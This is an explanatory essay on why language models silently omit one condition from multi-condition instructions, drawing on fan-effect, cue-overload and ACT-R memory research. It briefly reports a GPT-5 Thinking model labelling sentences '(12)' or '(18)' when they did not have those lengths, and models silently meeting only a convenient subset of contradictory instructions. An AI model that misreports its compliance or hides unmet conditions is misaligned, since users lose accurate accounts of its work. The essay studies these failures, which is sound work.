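# Why language models silently drop conditions from instructions, and what human memory research explains

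## What it means for a model to drop a condition silently

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time predicting what comes next. Most practical instructions to a model include conditions, such as a length, a format, a fact to include or a word to avoid. Researchers usually call these "constraints". In a conjunctive instruction, all the conditions must hold at once. Current models write fluently and meet most of the conditions, but often they miss one and the reply contains no sign of the omission. Psychologists have long studied a problem that looks similar, which is how people retrieve the right memory when the hints they have also fit other memories. Their theories suggest one explanation for the missing condition. Other explanations have little to do with memory, and the same faulty reply can fit several of them.

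Suppose a bank employee asks a model for an email to customers about a new savings account. The email must stay under 120 words, greet the reader by first name, state the 4.5% annual yield, avoid superlatives such as "best", and give the offer's closing date, 30 June, in the last line. The reply is 104 words long. It opens with "Dear Maria", states the yield in the second sentence, contains no superlatives, and ends with "We look forward to welcoming you." It reads well but doesn't mention the closing date.

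These are ordinary office demands. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from 21 conditions of this kind. They separate doing the task well from complying with the rules around it, a distinction that also applies to the bank email. It applies to agents too, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *MultiVerse* (2026), 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the end state and the final response but violated an instruction. The annotators had added instructions to provoke failures, so that share doesn't show how often this happens in everyday use.

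Silent neglect is output that ignores a condition the model could have met and doesn't mention the omission. The bank email qualifies if it does nothing to address the closing date, the model could have included the date, and the employee isn't told that it is missing. "Ignores" here describes only the text, not what happened inside the model.

### Telling neglect from other failures

A checker would give the same failing mark to replies that went wrong in different ways. The model may misread the condition, for example by taking 30 June as the day the account opens, so that the email follows a rule the employee never gave. It may attempt the condition and fall short. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives the example of a 48-word answer to a prompt that asked for 50 words, which earns about 0.96 in partial credit and still fails. The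 model may refuse openly, in which case the user at least knows the condition wasn't met. Or the conditions may be incompatible, so that no reply can meet them all.

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show such a forced choice in a request for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten sentences. GPT-4o wrote an email without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed it out and asked which version the user wanted. Failing to mention a contradiction is also a fault, and a common one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was good at spotting contradictions when asked to look for them, but alerted users in only 45% of cases when asked to write the text. In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave ten models contradictory instructions about videos, and only 60 of 1,000 replies mentioned a conflict. They describe the behaviour to avoid as "silently satisfying a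 convenient subset of the instruction". Such replies are as silent as the bank email, but they are not neglect in the sense defined above, because no reply could have met every condition.

Four checks help separate the cases: whether the model meets the condition when it is the only one given, whether the model can restate it, whether the output comes close to meeting it, and whether the model told the user that it had not met the condition.

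| Failure | Met when alone? | Restated correctly? | Near miss? | User told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent neglect | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Misreading | Often not | No | Only by luck | No |
| Failed attempt | Less reliably | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Open refusal | Varies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forced choice | Yes, each one | Yes | Varies | Sometimes |

These are expectations rather than laws, and every one of the checks has holes.

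The most useful check is whether the model follows the instruction when it is given alone. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o, by now an old model, followed single instructions: one about quotation marks every time, one to include certain keywords 98% of the time, and one to hit a specific character count only 62% of the time. Inability is therefore a poor explanation when GPT-4o leaves out the quotation marks in a longer prompt, but a fairly good one when it gets the character count wrong. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a lapse of the first kind, in which a model overlooks an instruction to put its answer in double quotation marks although nothing else in the prompt conflicts with it.

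Even if a model can meet each condition alone, the combination may still be infeasible. The same paper gives the example of a detailed technical explanation of quantum computing in at most 200 words, where each demand is easy alone but the two conflict. So it is also necessary to check whether any reply can meet all the conditions at once. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, kept a task in their benchmark only if a strong model met every condition in at least one of eight tries. That proves the instruction can be satisfied, but not that every weaker model could have satisfied it.

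Having the model restate the condition mostly serves to rule out misreading. If the employee asks what the last line had to contain and the model answers "the closing date, 30 June", the model can evidently read the rule. But the question points to the rule, and nothing in the half-written email did. A correct answer therefore shows only that the condition was available on request. The condition may still have had no influence while the model was writing, since models sometimes restate a rule and break it in the same reply.

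When a condition comes in degrees, as a word count does, a near miss is good evidence that the model tried to meet it. A model that ignored a request for 50 words would rarely write 48. The inference is much weaker for a prohibition. In Vasileva's tests, answers obeyed a ban on a letter only about half the time, yet their average partial credit was close to 100%. Vasileva interprets a large gap like this as a sign that the model understood the condition but failed to maintain it, which may be right for word counts. But an ordinary paragraph written without regard to a ban on the letter "k" would presumably also earn nearly full credit, since most of its words contain no "k". The closing date allows no near misses, because it is either in the last line or not, so the employee can infer very little from the absence of one.

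(The term itself needs care. In *VCIFBench*, a near miss is a reply that fails exactly one condition, however badly. The bank email is a near miss in that sense, and so were about three quarters of the failed replies from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.)

The easiest check is whether the reply told the user about the unmet condition, but this only shows whether the failure was silent, not whether the model dropped the condition. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that was asked for a letter alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the first sentence did not have 12 words. OpenAI had trained the model to report on its own compliance, and when a further prompt asked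 it to do so, it reported the failure. The letter itself did not tell the user about the problem, but it was a failed attempt to meet the condition, which had plainly shaped the text.

A pass or fail score hides these differences. Vasileva sorted 5,267 replies that had failed a letter ban. In 4,022, the letter appeared in the content itself. In 989, the model had refused, and the letter appeared in its explanation. In another 210, the model broke the rule by announcing it (a note that the text avoids "k" contains a "k"). The remaining 46 were artefacts of upper and lower case. GPT-5.2 had 493 failures and Llama 3.1 70B had 485, but 443 of GPT-5.2's were refusals, while Llama had no refusals.

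Even this sorting has no category for neglect. Vasileva defines the largest group as replies in which the model attempts the condition and violates it, but the group would also include replies written as if the ban did not exist. The nearest published label is probably "never applied" in *AgentHabit* (2026), an inventory of agent behaviour. It covers a known and applicable condition that the agent never works into its output. *AgentHabit* separates this label from those for impossible requests, such as "silently changes request". For impossible requests, it tells the person judging to establish first, independently of the reply, whether all the conditions can hold together. That order seems right, because someone who starts from the reply can easily mistake a contradiction in the prompt for a lapse in the model.

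### Finding an item and applying a rule

In human memory research, a stored memory is whatever a person has retained of a fact or an event. A cue is information present at retrieval that helps to select a stored memory. Someone trying to recall the name of a colleague who plays the cello has two cues, "colleague" and "cello", and each also fits other people.

A language model has no single counterpart to a stored memory. Its general knowledge sits in its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The instruction sits in the prompt, which the model splits into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes along with everything it has written so far. Most of today's models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention, though the name implies no awareness. For each token, the operation scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into shares that add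 up to one, and updates the token with a mix of information from the others in those proportions. A transformer runs many such operations side by side and in successive layers. Within each operation, a larger share for one token leaves less for the rest. In the bank email, the words "closing date" in the prompt can affect the last line only if information from them reaches the place where the model is writing, directly or through tokens in between.

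Conditions enter this machinery in two ways. In item search, the user wants something that meets several conditions: say, a novel by a woman, set in Lisbon, first in print before 1960, shorter than 300 pages and with a child as narrator. The conditions act as cues, and the thing to retrieve is a book, which the model may know from training or find through a search engine. Neglect here is a confident recommendation that fits four conditions and leaves out that the narrator is an adult. (There may be no such novel, in which case the request is a forced choice and a good answer would mention it.)

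The bank email requires rule retrieval, which means recalling a rule from the prompt and applying it at the relevant point in the output. Here the model has to retrieve the condition itself, and the cue, if that is the right word, is the approach of the last line. Some rules have no such point, like the ban on superlatives, which the model has to follow in every sentence.

A hypothesis about item search may therefore not hold for rule retrieval. One such hypothesis is that a cue becomes less effective as more memories are attached to it. In item search, this means that "set in Lisbon" is a weaker cue for any one novel when more novels are set there. For rule retrieval, the hypothesis would have to be that a rule is harder to retrieve when more rules concern the last line, or perhaps when more rules resemble each other. An experiment could easily confirm the hypothesis for one task and refute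 it for the other.

### Per-condition rate and joint rate

Studies of compliance report two rates, which are often confused. The per-condition rate is the share of individual conditions met, counted over all replies. The joint rate is the share of replies that meet every condition. The bank email met four of its five conditions, so it adds four successes out of five to the per-condition rate but counts as a failure in the joint rate.

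A small example shows how far apart the two can drift. Let a prompt have eight conditions, each met 95% of the time, and let the failures be independent, so that missing one condition makes missing another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all eight hold is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

About a third of the replies contain at least one failure, although no single condition is hard. This figure assumes that the conditions fail independently. With the same 95% rate for each condition, the joint rate would be 95% if all the misses fell in the same replies, and only 60% if no reply had more than one miss. The per-condition rate therefore does not determine the joint rate, and the difference between the actual joint rate and the product of the per-condition rates is a clue to whether conditions fail together or separately.

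Xu and colleagues also found the gap in real data. On the *ComplexIF* tasks about matters such as tone and audience, models met 90.6% of individual conditions, but even the best model met every condition in only 76.5% of tasks.

Studies define their scores differently, which can mislead readers. In *CFBench*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculate the share of conditions each reply meets and then average those shares, which gives short instructions more influence. If one reply meets two of two conditions and another meets four of eight, their method yields 75%, whereas pooling all ten conditions yields 60%. Despite its name, the "prompt-level accuracy" that Purpura and colleagues report is the share of conditions a reply meets, not a joint rate.

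### Five candidate explanations

Five explanations for a dropped condition recur in what follows, and more than one of them can be true of the same reply.

- Retrieval competition: the conditions compete for the same cues or for limited attention, and the closing date loses.
- Independent accumulation: each condition fails now and then on its own, so the chance that all of them hold shrinks as the list grows.
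- Execution difficulty: the model tries to meet the condition but cannot keep it up, as with an exact word count over a long text.
- Competing habit: a strongly preferred output overrides the condition, as in the opening example of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), where a model asked to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" answers "Paris".
- Recall without action: the condition is available to the model, which could repeat it on request, but it does not govern what the model writes.

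## The fan effect and cue overload in human memory

Retrieval competition comes more directly from memory research than the other four explanations do. Its best-known evidence is the fan effect, in which people take longer to recognise a fact when they know more facts about the same things. A second line of work, on cue overload, concerns memories that people fail to retrieve at all.

### Anderson's people and places

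In 1974 the psychologist John R. Anderson had volunteers memorise 26 sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one to three sentences. The volunteers answered questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" and "Who is in the park?" until their recall was perfect (Anderson, 1983, *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*). They then saw sentences one at a time and pressed a key to indicate whether they had studied each one. The false sentences put people and places from the list into new pairs, so no single word showed that a sentence was false.

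The fan of "lawyer" is the number of sentences the volunteer learned about lawyers. A 2-1 sentence has a person with a fan of two and a place with a fan of one. The table gives the mean times in seconds, with the time for true sentences before the slash and the time for false ones after it.

| Fan of the place | Person's fan 1 | Person's fan 2 | Person's fan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.111 / 1.197 | 1.174 / 1.221 | 1.222 / 1.264 |
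| 2 | 1.167 / 1.250 | 1.198 / 1.356 | 1.222 / 1.291 |
| 3 | 1.153 / 1.262 | 1.233 / 1.471 | 1.357 / 1.465 |

With a few small exceptions, the times rise along both the rows and the columns. The hardest true sentences took about a quarter of a second longer than the easiest. Errors were rare, and Anderson attributes them to haste, because people usually corrected themselves right after pressing the wrong key. So this experiment shows that people were slower to recall facts they still remembered. But a model that leaves out the closing date has failed outright, so the comparison needs further evidence that competition also causes failures.

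In Anderson's explanation, each concept has a limited amount of activation to pass on. Reading "The lawyer is in the park" activates the concepts of lawyer and park, and activation spreads from each to the facts stored with it. People recognise the sentence once enough activation from both concepts reaches the same fact. The more facts a concept has (its "fan"), the less activation each fact gets, and the longer recognition takes. When a sentence is false, activation from the two concepts doesn't meet at a single fact, and people answer "no" after a wait. They must wait longer when the fan is high, or they would reject true sentences that are slow to recognise.

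This explains why a 2-2 sentence should be slower than a 1-3 sentence, although the fans add up to four in both. Suppose each concept divides one unit of activation equally among its facts. The 2-2 fact then receives two halves, or 1 unit, while the 1-3 fact receives a whole unit from one concept and a third from the other, or 1.33 units. (ACT-R, the theory Anderson later built on this idea, uses a different formula that gives the same ordering.) The times for false sentences fit this prediction well, at 1.356 seconds for 2-2 and an average of 1.263 seconds for 1-3 and 3-1. The true sentences are weak evidence, because the gap is only a hundredth of a second and 3-1 was slower than 2-2.

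The results are also evidence against the idea that people check the stored facts one by one. If they checked only the facts about the person, the fan of the place wouldn't matter, but it did. If they checked the facts about both, or started from either one at random, only the total would matter, and 2-2 would take as long as 1-3, which it didn't. A one-by-one search should also make each extra fact add about twice as much time for false sentences as for true ones, since people would find a true fact halfway through the list on average but would have to finish the list to reject a false one. Going from a fan of one to a fan of three actually added about 0.10 seconds for true sentences and 0.14 for false ones. These objections don't rule out the possibility that two searches could run side by side, one through the person's facts and one through the place's, with the answer coming from whichever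 finishes first.

A later experiment by King and Anderson is closer to the problem of instructions with several conditions. Volunteers learned pairs of sentences such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer", and then judged whether a verb and a noun came from the same sentence. They were slower and made more errors on false combinations, such as "touched" and "lawyer", when the two sentences shared a subject. Anderson's explanation is that activation from the two words met through their shared link to the doctor. People can thus come close to accepting a combination they never learned because its parts are familiar and connected.

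The number of competing facts matters less than their relative strength. Anderson compared a lawyer with two facts, each studied three times per block, with a farmer who had four facts, one studied three times and the others once each. People retrieved the farmer's frequent fact about as fast as either fact about the lawyer, despite the farmer's higher fan. All three facts had received half of the practice for their person. Comparing two prompts by their number of rules would therefore be a poor way to measure competition if one rule is much stronger than the rest.

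The fan effect also occurs with knowledge from outside the laboratory. Lewis and Anderson taught people invented facts about famous figures, such as that Napoleon Bonaparte was from India. The more invented facts people learned about a figure, the longer they took to recognise things they already knew about him. But people who know more about a subject are not always slower to retrieve facts about it. Anderson's volunteers took 2.16 seconds to verify that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for the less familiar Birch Bayh. Practice partly explains this. In a five-week experiment, people saw each sentence 600 times, and their response times for high-fan and low-fan sentences fell towards the same minimum of 0.36 seconds.

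### Cue overload

In 1975 Watkins and Watkins introduced the principle of cue overload, under which a cue becomes less effective as it covers more memories. As Gardiner (1983) describes it in *Tests of the Generality of the Cue-Overload Principle*, the principle doesn't specify how steeply effectiveness declines or what causes the decline.

Watkins and Watkins used cue overload to explain a familiar laboratory result. People see three words, do something distracting for a few seconds and then try to recall the words. If every set of three comes from the same category, such as birds, recall gets worse from one trial to the next. If the category then changes, recall improves. Psychologists call the decline a build-up of proactive inhibition, meaning that earlier learning interferes with later learning. Watkins and Watkins proposed that people use the category as their cue. After four trials,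 "bird" covers twelve words, but people need only the last three. When the category changes, the new cue covers only the three words they need.

Cues that narrow the search can help people recall the later words, which is evidence that people don't simply take those words in less well. In a 1972 experiment by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (a different Gardiner), the words came from one subcategory, such as wild flowers, for three trials and from a related one, such as garden flowers, on the fourth. This small change did not improve recall by itself, but people who received a cue naming the new subcategory recalled clearly more words. The words must have been in memory, but the broad cue was not enough to retrieve them.

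Craik and Tulving attached one, four or eight targets to a cue and found that people were less likely to retrieve a target as the number of targets rose. Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012) cite this experiment in *Memory as Discrimination* as a clear case of cue overload. Attaching too many memories to a cue can therefore make people fail to recall them, not just recall them more slowly, at least when they haven't drilled the material to perfection, as Anderson's volunteers had.

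Recall also depends on a person's working-memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. In *Working memory capacity and retrieval limitations from long-term memory* (2012), Unsworth, Spillers and Brewer gave students lists of 24 words from four categories. When students received the category names, recall rose by 10 percentage points in the low-capacity group and 4 points in the high-capacity group, which still recalled more. The low-capacity group caught up only when the cues were specific enough to point to a smaller set of words.

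Gardiner also warns that the principle can become circular, because researchers can attribute poor recall to an overloaded cue and good recall to some other cue. In one set of experiments, a change of ink colour restored recall for meaningless letter groups but not for words, and the principle doesn't explain why colour would be a cue only for the letter groups. Craik and Tulving avoided this problem by choosing the cue themselves and fixing its load in advance. In Gardiner's own experiments, the principle failed when she varied how strongly the words belonged to their category, much as a bare count of facts had failed in Anderson's comparison of the lawyer and the farmer.

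Cue load is easy to confuse with fan, list length, and the match between study and test. Fan is the closest to cue load. In Anderson's experiment, the words of the test sentence are the cues, so the fan of "lawyer" and the load on the cue "lawyer" are the same number. However, fan researchers mostly measure response time, while cue-overload researchers mostly measure recall. List length is the number of things a person has learned in the session, regardless of what they are attached to. The match between study and test is how closely the cues at retrieval repeat what the person took in while learning.

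Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, varied list length and cue load separately, using lists of 12, 24 or 48 words with one, two or four words per category. People recalled more when they received the category names, and this advantage grew with the length of the list but shrank as the categories got larger. Much of the harm from a long list seems to come from linking too many words to the vague cue "the list", a problem that a narrower cue can avoid. By the same reasoning, if only one of a prompt's twenty rules concerns the last line of an email, the cue "last line" is linked to a single rule.

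### Cues that single out the target

In the early 2000s James Nairne argued that a cue helps only to the extent that it singles out the target from everything else that might come to mind. A closer match between study and test does not improve retrieval by itself, he argued, though many psychologists have assumed that it does and treated overload as secondary. Lu and Goh (2009), in *Testing the Myth of the Encoding-Retrieval Match*, illustrate this with a search for a boy in school uniform. That description makes him easy to find in a room full of adults but barely helps in a school cafeteria, though it fits him equally well in both.

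Nairne expressed the argument as a ratio, which Poirier and colleagues also use. Let s(X, E) stand for how well the cue X matches the event E. The probability of retrieving the target E₁ from among n candidates is then

P(E₁) = s(X, E₁) / [s(X, E₁) + s(X, E₂) + … + s(X, Eₙ)]

The numerator is the match with the target, and the denominator adds up the matches with all the candidates. A better match helps only if the numerator grows by a larger proportion than the denominator.

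Suppose someone is trying to recall the name of Ana, a colleague who plays the cello, and the names of three other colleagues compete with hers. The cue "cello" matches Ana with a strength of 8 and each of the others with a strength of 1, so the chance of retrieving Ana is 8/11, or 73%. A second cue, "colleague", matches all four people with a strength of 4. If the strengths add up, Ana's match rises from 8 to 12, but each of the others' rises from 1 to 5, and her chance falls to 12/27, or 44%. If the second cue had matched only Ana, her chance would have risen to 12/15, or 80%.

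The fall in Ana's chance depends on adding the strengths, which is an assumption of the example and not part of the ratio rule. If we multiply them instead, Ana's strength is 32 and each rival's is 4, so her chance stays at 73%. A cue that all candidates share equally then has no effect. Under the ratio rule, a shared cue can therefore hurt, but whether it does depends on how memory combines cues.

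Lu and Goh tested whether a second cue improves recall. Forty students studied lists of ten unrelated word pairs, such as "abort" and "donkey", and were then shown either "abort" alone or "abort" together with "a four-footed animal". When the donkey was the only animal on the list, the second cue raised recall from 24% to 37%. When all ten targets were animals, recall was 28% with or without the second cue. As Nairne predicted, the shared cue increased the match between the cues and the memory without improving recall. It didn't reduce recall either, which fits the idea that cue strengths are multiplied better than the idea that they are added.

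A further experiment by Lu and Goh suggests that the match still matters. They held the overload constant and compared cues from the study list with new ones. The studied cues worked better at both levels of load. The figures were 41% against 35% for strongly associated new cues when the load was low, and 24% against 16% when it was high.

Poirier and colleagues looked for actual harm and measured speed, because competition may slow people down before it causes errors. In one of their four experiments, students learned three adjectives for each of four people. Luke was mild, gentle and bright, and Sophie was chaotic, fair and bright, so "gentle" was unique to Luke but "bright" was shared. The students then saw one or two adjectives and clicked on the right name as quickly as they could. If speed depends on how well the cues match the target, "gentle" and "bright" together should work at least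 as well as "gentle" alone. Adding "bright" should slow people down if speed depends instead on how well the cues single out the target.

The other experiments used shapes as cues for nonsense syllables, furniture for named rooms, and fruit for farm animals. The table gives mean response times in seconds on correct trials.

| Cues shown | Shapes, syllables | Adjectives, people | Furniture, rooms | Fruit, animals |
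|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unique | 1.59 | 1.88 | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| One unique, one shared | 1.91 | 2.15 | 1.55 | 1.21 |
| Two unique | 1.62 | 1.83 | – | 0.90 |
| One unique, two shared | – | – | 1.60 | – |
| Two shared | – | – | 2.52 | – |

Adding a shared cue slowed people by between 0.11 and 0.32 seconds in all four experiments. Reading a second cue can't explain the delay, since people were about as fast with two unique cues as with one. In the fruit experiment, the unique and shared cues together matched everything the students had seen at study, yet the students were still slower than with the unique cue alone. Adding the shared cue to the unique one didn't reduce accuracy, though. Together with Lu and Goh's flat recall figures, this supports a weaker claim than the numerical example suggests. A superfluous shared cue makes the target harder to retrieve, but people in these experiments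 still retrieved it about as often.

In the furniture experiment, the case with two shared cues is the most relevant to conjunctive instructions. Each room had a bed, a bookcase and a sofa. Two rooms had the same bed and two had the same sofa, but only one room had both that bed and that sofa. Although the pair was enough to identify the room, people took 2.52 seconds and chose correctly only 84% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the other combinations. People evidently find it harder to use two shared cues together than a single distinctive one, even with just four candidates and material they have recently studied. Item searches often depend on shared cues in the same way. For example, many novels are set in Lisbon and many have a child as narrator, so a search needs both conditions to narrow them down.

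The design may partly explain the size of that result. The bookcase was always unique, so students could learn to rely on it and pay less attention to the bed and the sofa. But they had not ignored the bed and the sofa. When they saw just one of these, and either of two rooms was a correct answer, they took 1.72 seconds and were right 97% of the time. Most of the difficulty appeared when they had to combine the two.

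### Facts that form one picture

People often combine related facts into one picture, whereas the account so far treats them as separate items attached to a common concept. Smith and colleagues taught people that a man called Marty produced the sour note and realised his seam was split. Adding an unrelated third fact, that Marty painted the old barn, slowed recognition, as the fan effect predicts. But adding that Marty played the damaged bagpipes, which connects the first two facts, did not slow it.

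The psychologist Gabriel Radvansky built a rival account on cases of this kind. Its central idea is the situation model, or mental model, which *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) defines as an integrated mental representation of a described state of affairs. Several objects in one high school can belong to a single model, but one potted palm in three different buildings needs three. In this account, only separate models compete with each other, so people should be slower when an object is in several places, but not when a place contains several objects.

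The prediction reverses for people in small places. A phone booth holds one person at a time, but one person can visit several phone booths, so the natural model is about the person. In recognition experiments, Radvansky (1992), *Recognition, Recall, and Mental Models*, found that people organised facts about objects by location and facts about people in small places by person. A theory that only counts links has difficulty explaining this, because the number of links did not distinguish the two cases.

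Anderson and Lynne Reder replied in 1999 that competition between associations is enough to explain the pattern, provided that people give some concepts more weight than others. If the object matters more to them than the place, its fan will have the larger effect. Radvansky (1999) defended mental models against this reply in *The Fan Effect*. The weights can reproduce the pattern, but the reply would be stronger if something other than the response times determined them. In Radvansky's account, what can exist together in one place determines which fan has the larger effect, so the prediction can be made before anyone measures a response. Anderson's own table doesn't settle the matter. For true sentences, going from one fact to three slowed responses more for the person (0.12 seconds) than for the place (0.08 seconds), as one would expect if people pictured everyone in the park together.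 For false sentences, it slowed them less for the person (0.10 seconds) than for the place (0.17 seconds).

Reder and Anderson had earlier given an answer that was more damaging for integrated facts like Marty's. They suspected that people were judging whether a fact fitted the story rather than retrieving the fact itself. They taught people facts about a doctor taking a train and varied the false sentences in the test. When the false sentences were unrelated to trains ("The doctor put soap in the washer"), the number of train facts made no difference, as in the experiment on Marty. When they were related ("The doctor got on the train", which people had learned about someone else), recognition became much slower and a large fan effect returned. Reder and Ross then asked people to judge only whether a sentence was consistent with what they had studied, and people were faster when they had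 learned more facts on the theme.

This answer works less well for the potted palm, because nothing about a high school makes a palm more plausible there than in a hotel. Each side may therefore be right about its own materials. For stories with a theme, at least, the fan effect disappears when people need only the gist and returns when they need the exact fact.

Grouping helped in another way even when the false sentences were related. Some people learned facts about the doctor's running as well as the train journey. The second theme slowed them down, but the number of running facts did not affect how fast they judged a train fact. Anderson proposes that people attach each theme to the doctor as a unit, so activation divides first between the themes and then among the facts within the relevant one.

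If something similar holds for instructions, conditions that describe one coherent picture should compete less than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, a request for a formal letter to a customer might specify a salutation, a polite tone and a signature, any one of which suggests the others. On Radvansky's account, few such conditions should be lost as more are added. Reder and Anderson's results suggest a limit, because a coherent picture helps with anything that fits it but doesn't help distinguish the required detail from a plausible alternative. An email about a savings account could end equally well with "We look forward to welcoming you" or "The offer closes on 30 June", so a writer who remembers the gist but not the exact condition could produce the wrong ending.

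## How ACT-R models retrieval with several cues

The fan effect and cue overload explain only why a cue becomes less effective. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) predicts which memory a person retrieves when several cues point to slightly different ones. Researchers run it as a computer program that performs the same tasks as volunteers. The program assigns every stored memory an activation value and retrieves the memory with the highest value. A good fit with the cues and familiarity both raise activation, so a memory that fits all the cues but one can still have the highest activation.

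### From activation to response time

The activation of a memory i is

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Bᵢ is the base-level activation, which reflects how recently and how often the person has used the memory. The sum adds the support from each cue j. Sⱼᵢ is the strength of the association between the cue and the memory, and Wⱼ is the cue's weight, which psychologists interpret as the share of attention the person gives it. (This is attention in the everyday sense, not the operation in a transformer.) The weights sum to one, so each of n equally weighted cues has a weight of 1/n. A cue that isn't part of the memory adds nothing. For a cue that is,

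Sⱼᵢ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

where S is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the fan therefore costs the same amount, 0.69. Higher activation means a faster response:

T = I + F e^(−Aᵢ)

Here I is the time people need to read the sentence and press the key, and F converts activation into time.

Take a true sentence from Anderson's 1974 experiment in which the person and the place both have a fan of two. In 1999 Anderson and Reder used S = 1.45, F = 613 milliseconds and I = 845 milliseconds, and gave a third of the weight each to the person, the place and the word "in". Every sentence contains "in", so its contribution never varies and the calculation can leave it out. With base-level activation set to zero,

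A = ⅓ × (1.45 − 0.69) + ⅓ × (1.45 − 0.69) ≈ 0.50

and T comes to about 1.22 seconds, against 1.20 in the experiment. The same calculation for the other combinations gives the following times, in seconds. Where the two fans differ, the observed time is the average of the two possible orders.

| Fans | Activation | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
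| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 1.36 |

The predicted order is right throughout, and no prediction is off by more than about 0.04 seconds, though three adjustable constants helped the fit. Adding the logarithms of the fans is the same as multiplying the fans, so 2-2 (a product of four) is slower than 1-3 (a product of three). Kwok, West and Kelly (2015), in *The fan effect in overlapping data sets and logical inference*, also tested the model on new material. They taught ten graduate students which objects were in which containers and predicted their response times well without changing the constants.

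The logarithm comes from a theory about what memory is for. Brasoveanu (2015) explains in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory* that Sⱼᵢ approximates the logarithm of the probability of the memory given the cue, divided by its probability without the cue. If a person has m equally likely memories and the cue fits some of them, this ratio is m divided by the fan, and its logarithm is ln(m) − ln(fan). On this reading, S is the logarithm of the number of memories. The fitted value of 1.45 would then mean that memory held about four facts, but the volunteers had learned 26. In practice, S is just a constant chosen to fit the times.

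Activation works like a logarithm, so adding up the cues amounts to multiplying their strengths. A cue that every candidate shares therefore can't change which candidate has the highest activation. But a shared cue does take weight from the cues that distinguish the target, which would explain the delays that Poirier and colleagues measured. With Anderson and Reder's constants, a single unique cue gives an activation of 1.45. Adding a second unique cue leaves activation at 1.45, while adding a cue shared by two memories instead lowers it to 1.10.

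The equations fit the furniture experiment only in part. Compared with one unique cue, they predict a delay of 0.06 seconds for adding one shared cue, 0.08 for adding two, and 0.14 when people have only two shared cues. The observed delays were 0.11, 0.16 and 1.08 seconds. Doubling F would bring the first two predictions close to the observed delays, but not the third. Perhaps people with only two shared cues first retrieved the wrong room, rejected it and tried again. Kwok and colleagues found signs of this kind of search when students had to combine two facts, such as that the apple was in the bucket and the bucket was in the yard. The students took longer than a single retrieval would take, and mostly longer than two successful ones.

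### Familiarity

Base-level activation has its own equation:

Bᵢ = ln(Σₖ tₖ^(−d))

where tₖ is the time since the kth use of the memory and d, usually 0.5, is the rate at which the benefit of each use fades. In a 2004 overview of the theory written with five colleagues, Anderson simplifies this for n uses to a constant plus 0.5 × ln(n). Using a memory four times as often thus raises its activation by 0.69, which is what it would gain if the fan of a cue with full weight halved.

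Practice can make up for poor cues. In an experiment by Pirolli and Anderson, people practised recognising the same sentences for ten days, and by the end they recognised the high-fan sentences faster than they had recognised the low-fan ones at the start. According to the equations, a 3-3 fact needs about 4.3 times as much practice as a 1-1 fact to be recognised equally quickly. In that experiment, practice helped people find the right answer, but it would strengthen a wrong answer just as much.

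### The weight of each cue

Anderson and Reder replied to Radvansky by giving the cues unequal weights. They fitted the response times from Radvansky's experiments with objects and locations using a weight of 0.53 for the object and 0.14 for the location. With these weights, raising the fan from one to three lowers activation by 0.58 for the object but by only 0.15 for the location. On this interpretation, the location's fan hardly mattered because people largely ignored that cue.

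In 2004 a team that included Anderson and Reder tried to control the weights in advance instead of inferring them from response times. Thirty-six students memorised 28 sentences about people in places. One group saw a photograph of each person, answered only questions about where that person was, and was told to organise the sentences by person. The other group saw the places laid out in a grid, answered only questions about who was there, and was told to organise the sentences by place. If people build mental models, the fan of the concept they organise by should matter less. ACT-R predicts that it should matter more, because that concept gets more attention.

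Both groups behaved as ACT-R predicts. In the person group, each extra fact about a person added 98 milliseconds and each extra fact about a place added 63. In the place group, each extra fact about a place added 118 milliseconds and each extra fact about a person added 73. Weights of 0.40 for the emphasised concept and 0.27 for the other fitted the times acceptably, but equal weights did not.

The fan of the place had the larger effect even though several people in one stadium form a single situation. This result counters an objection that a defender of mental models could raise, that the person group had no model to build because a lawyer in an airport, a stadium and a classroom was never a single situation. The experiment shows that attention can produce an uneven fan effect, but not that it did so in Radvansky's data, where nobody had told people what to focus on.

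The students also made a fair number of mistakes, unlike Anderson's volunteers in 1974. When both fans were one, they recognised about 95% of the true sentences. When both were three, the person group recognised 79% and the place group 85%.

### Noise, the threshold and partial matches

To produce errors, ACT-R adds random noise to each activation and retrieves nothing if no memory reaches a threshold, τ. The chance that a memory with activation A exceeds the threshold is

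Pr = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

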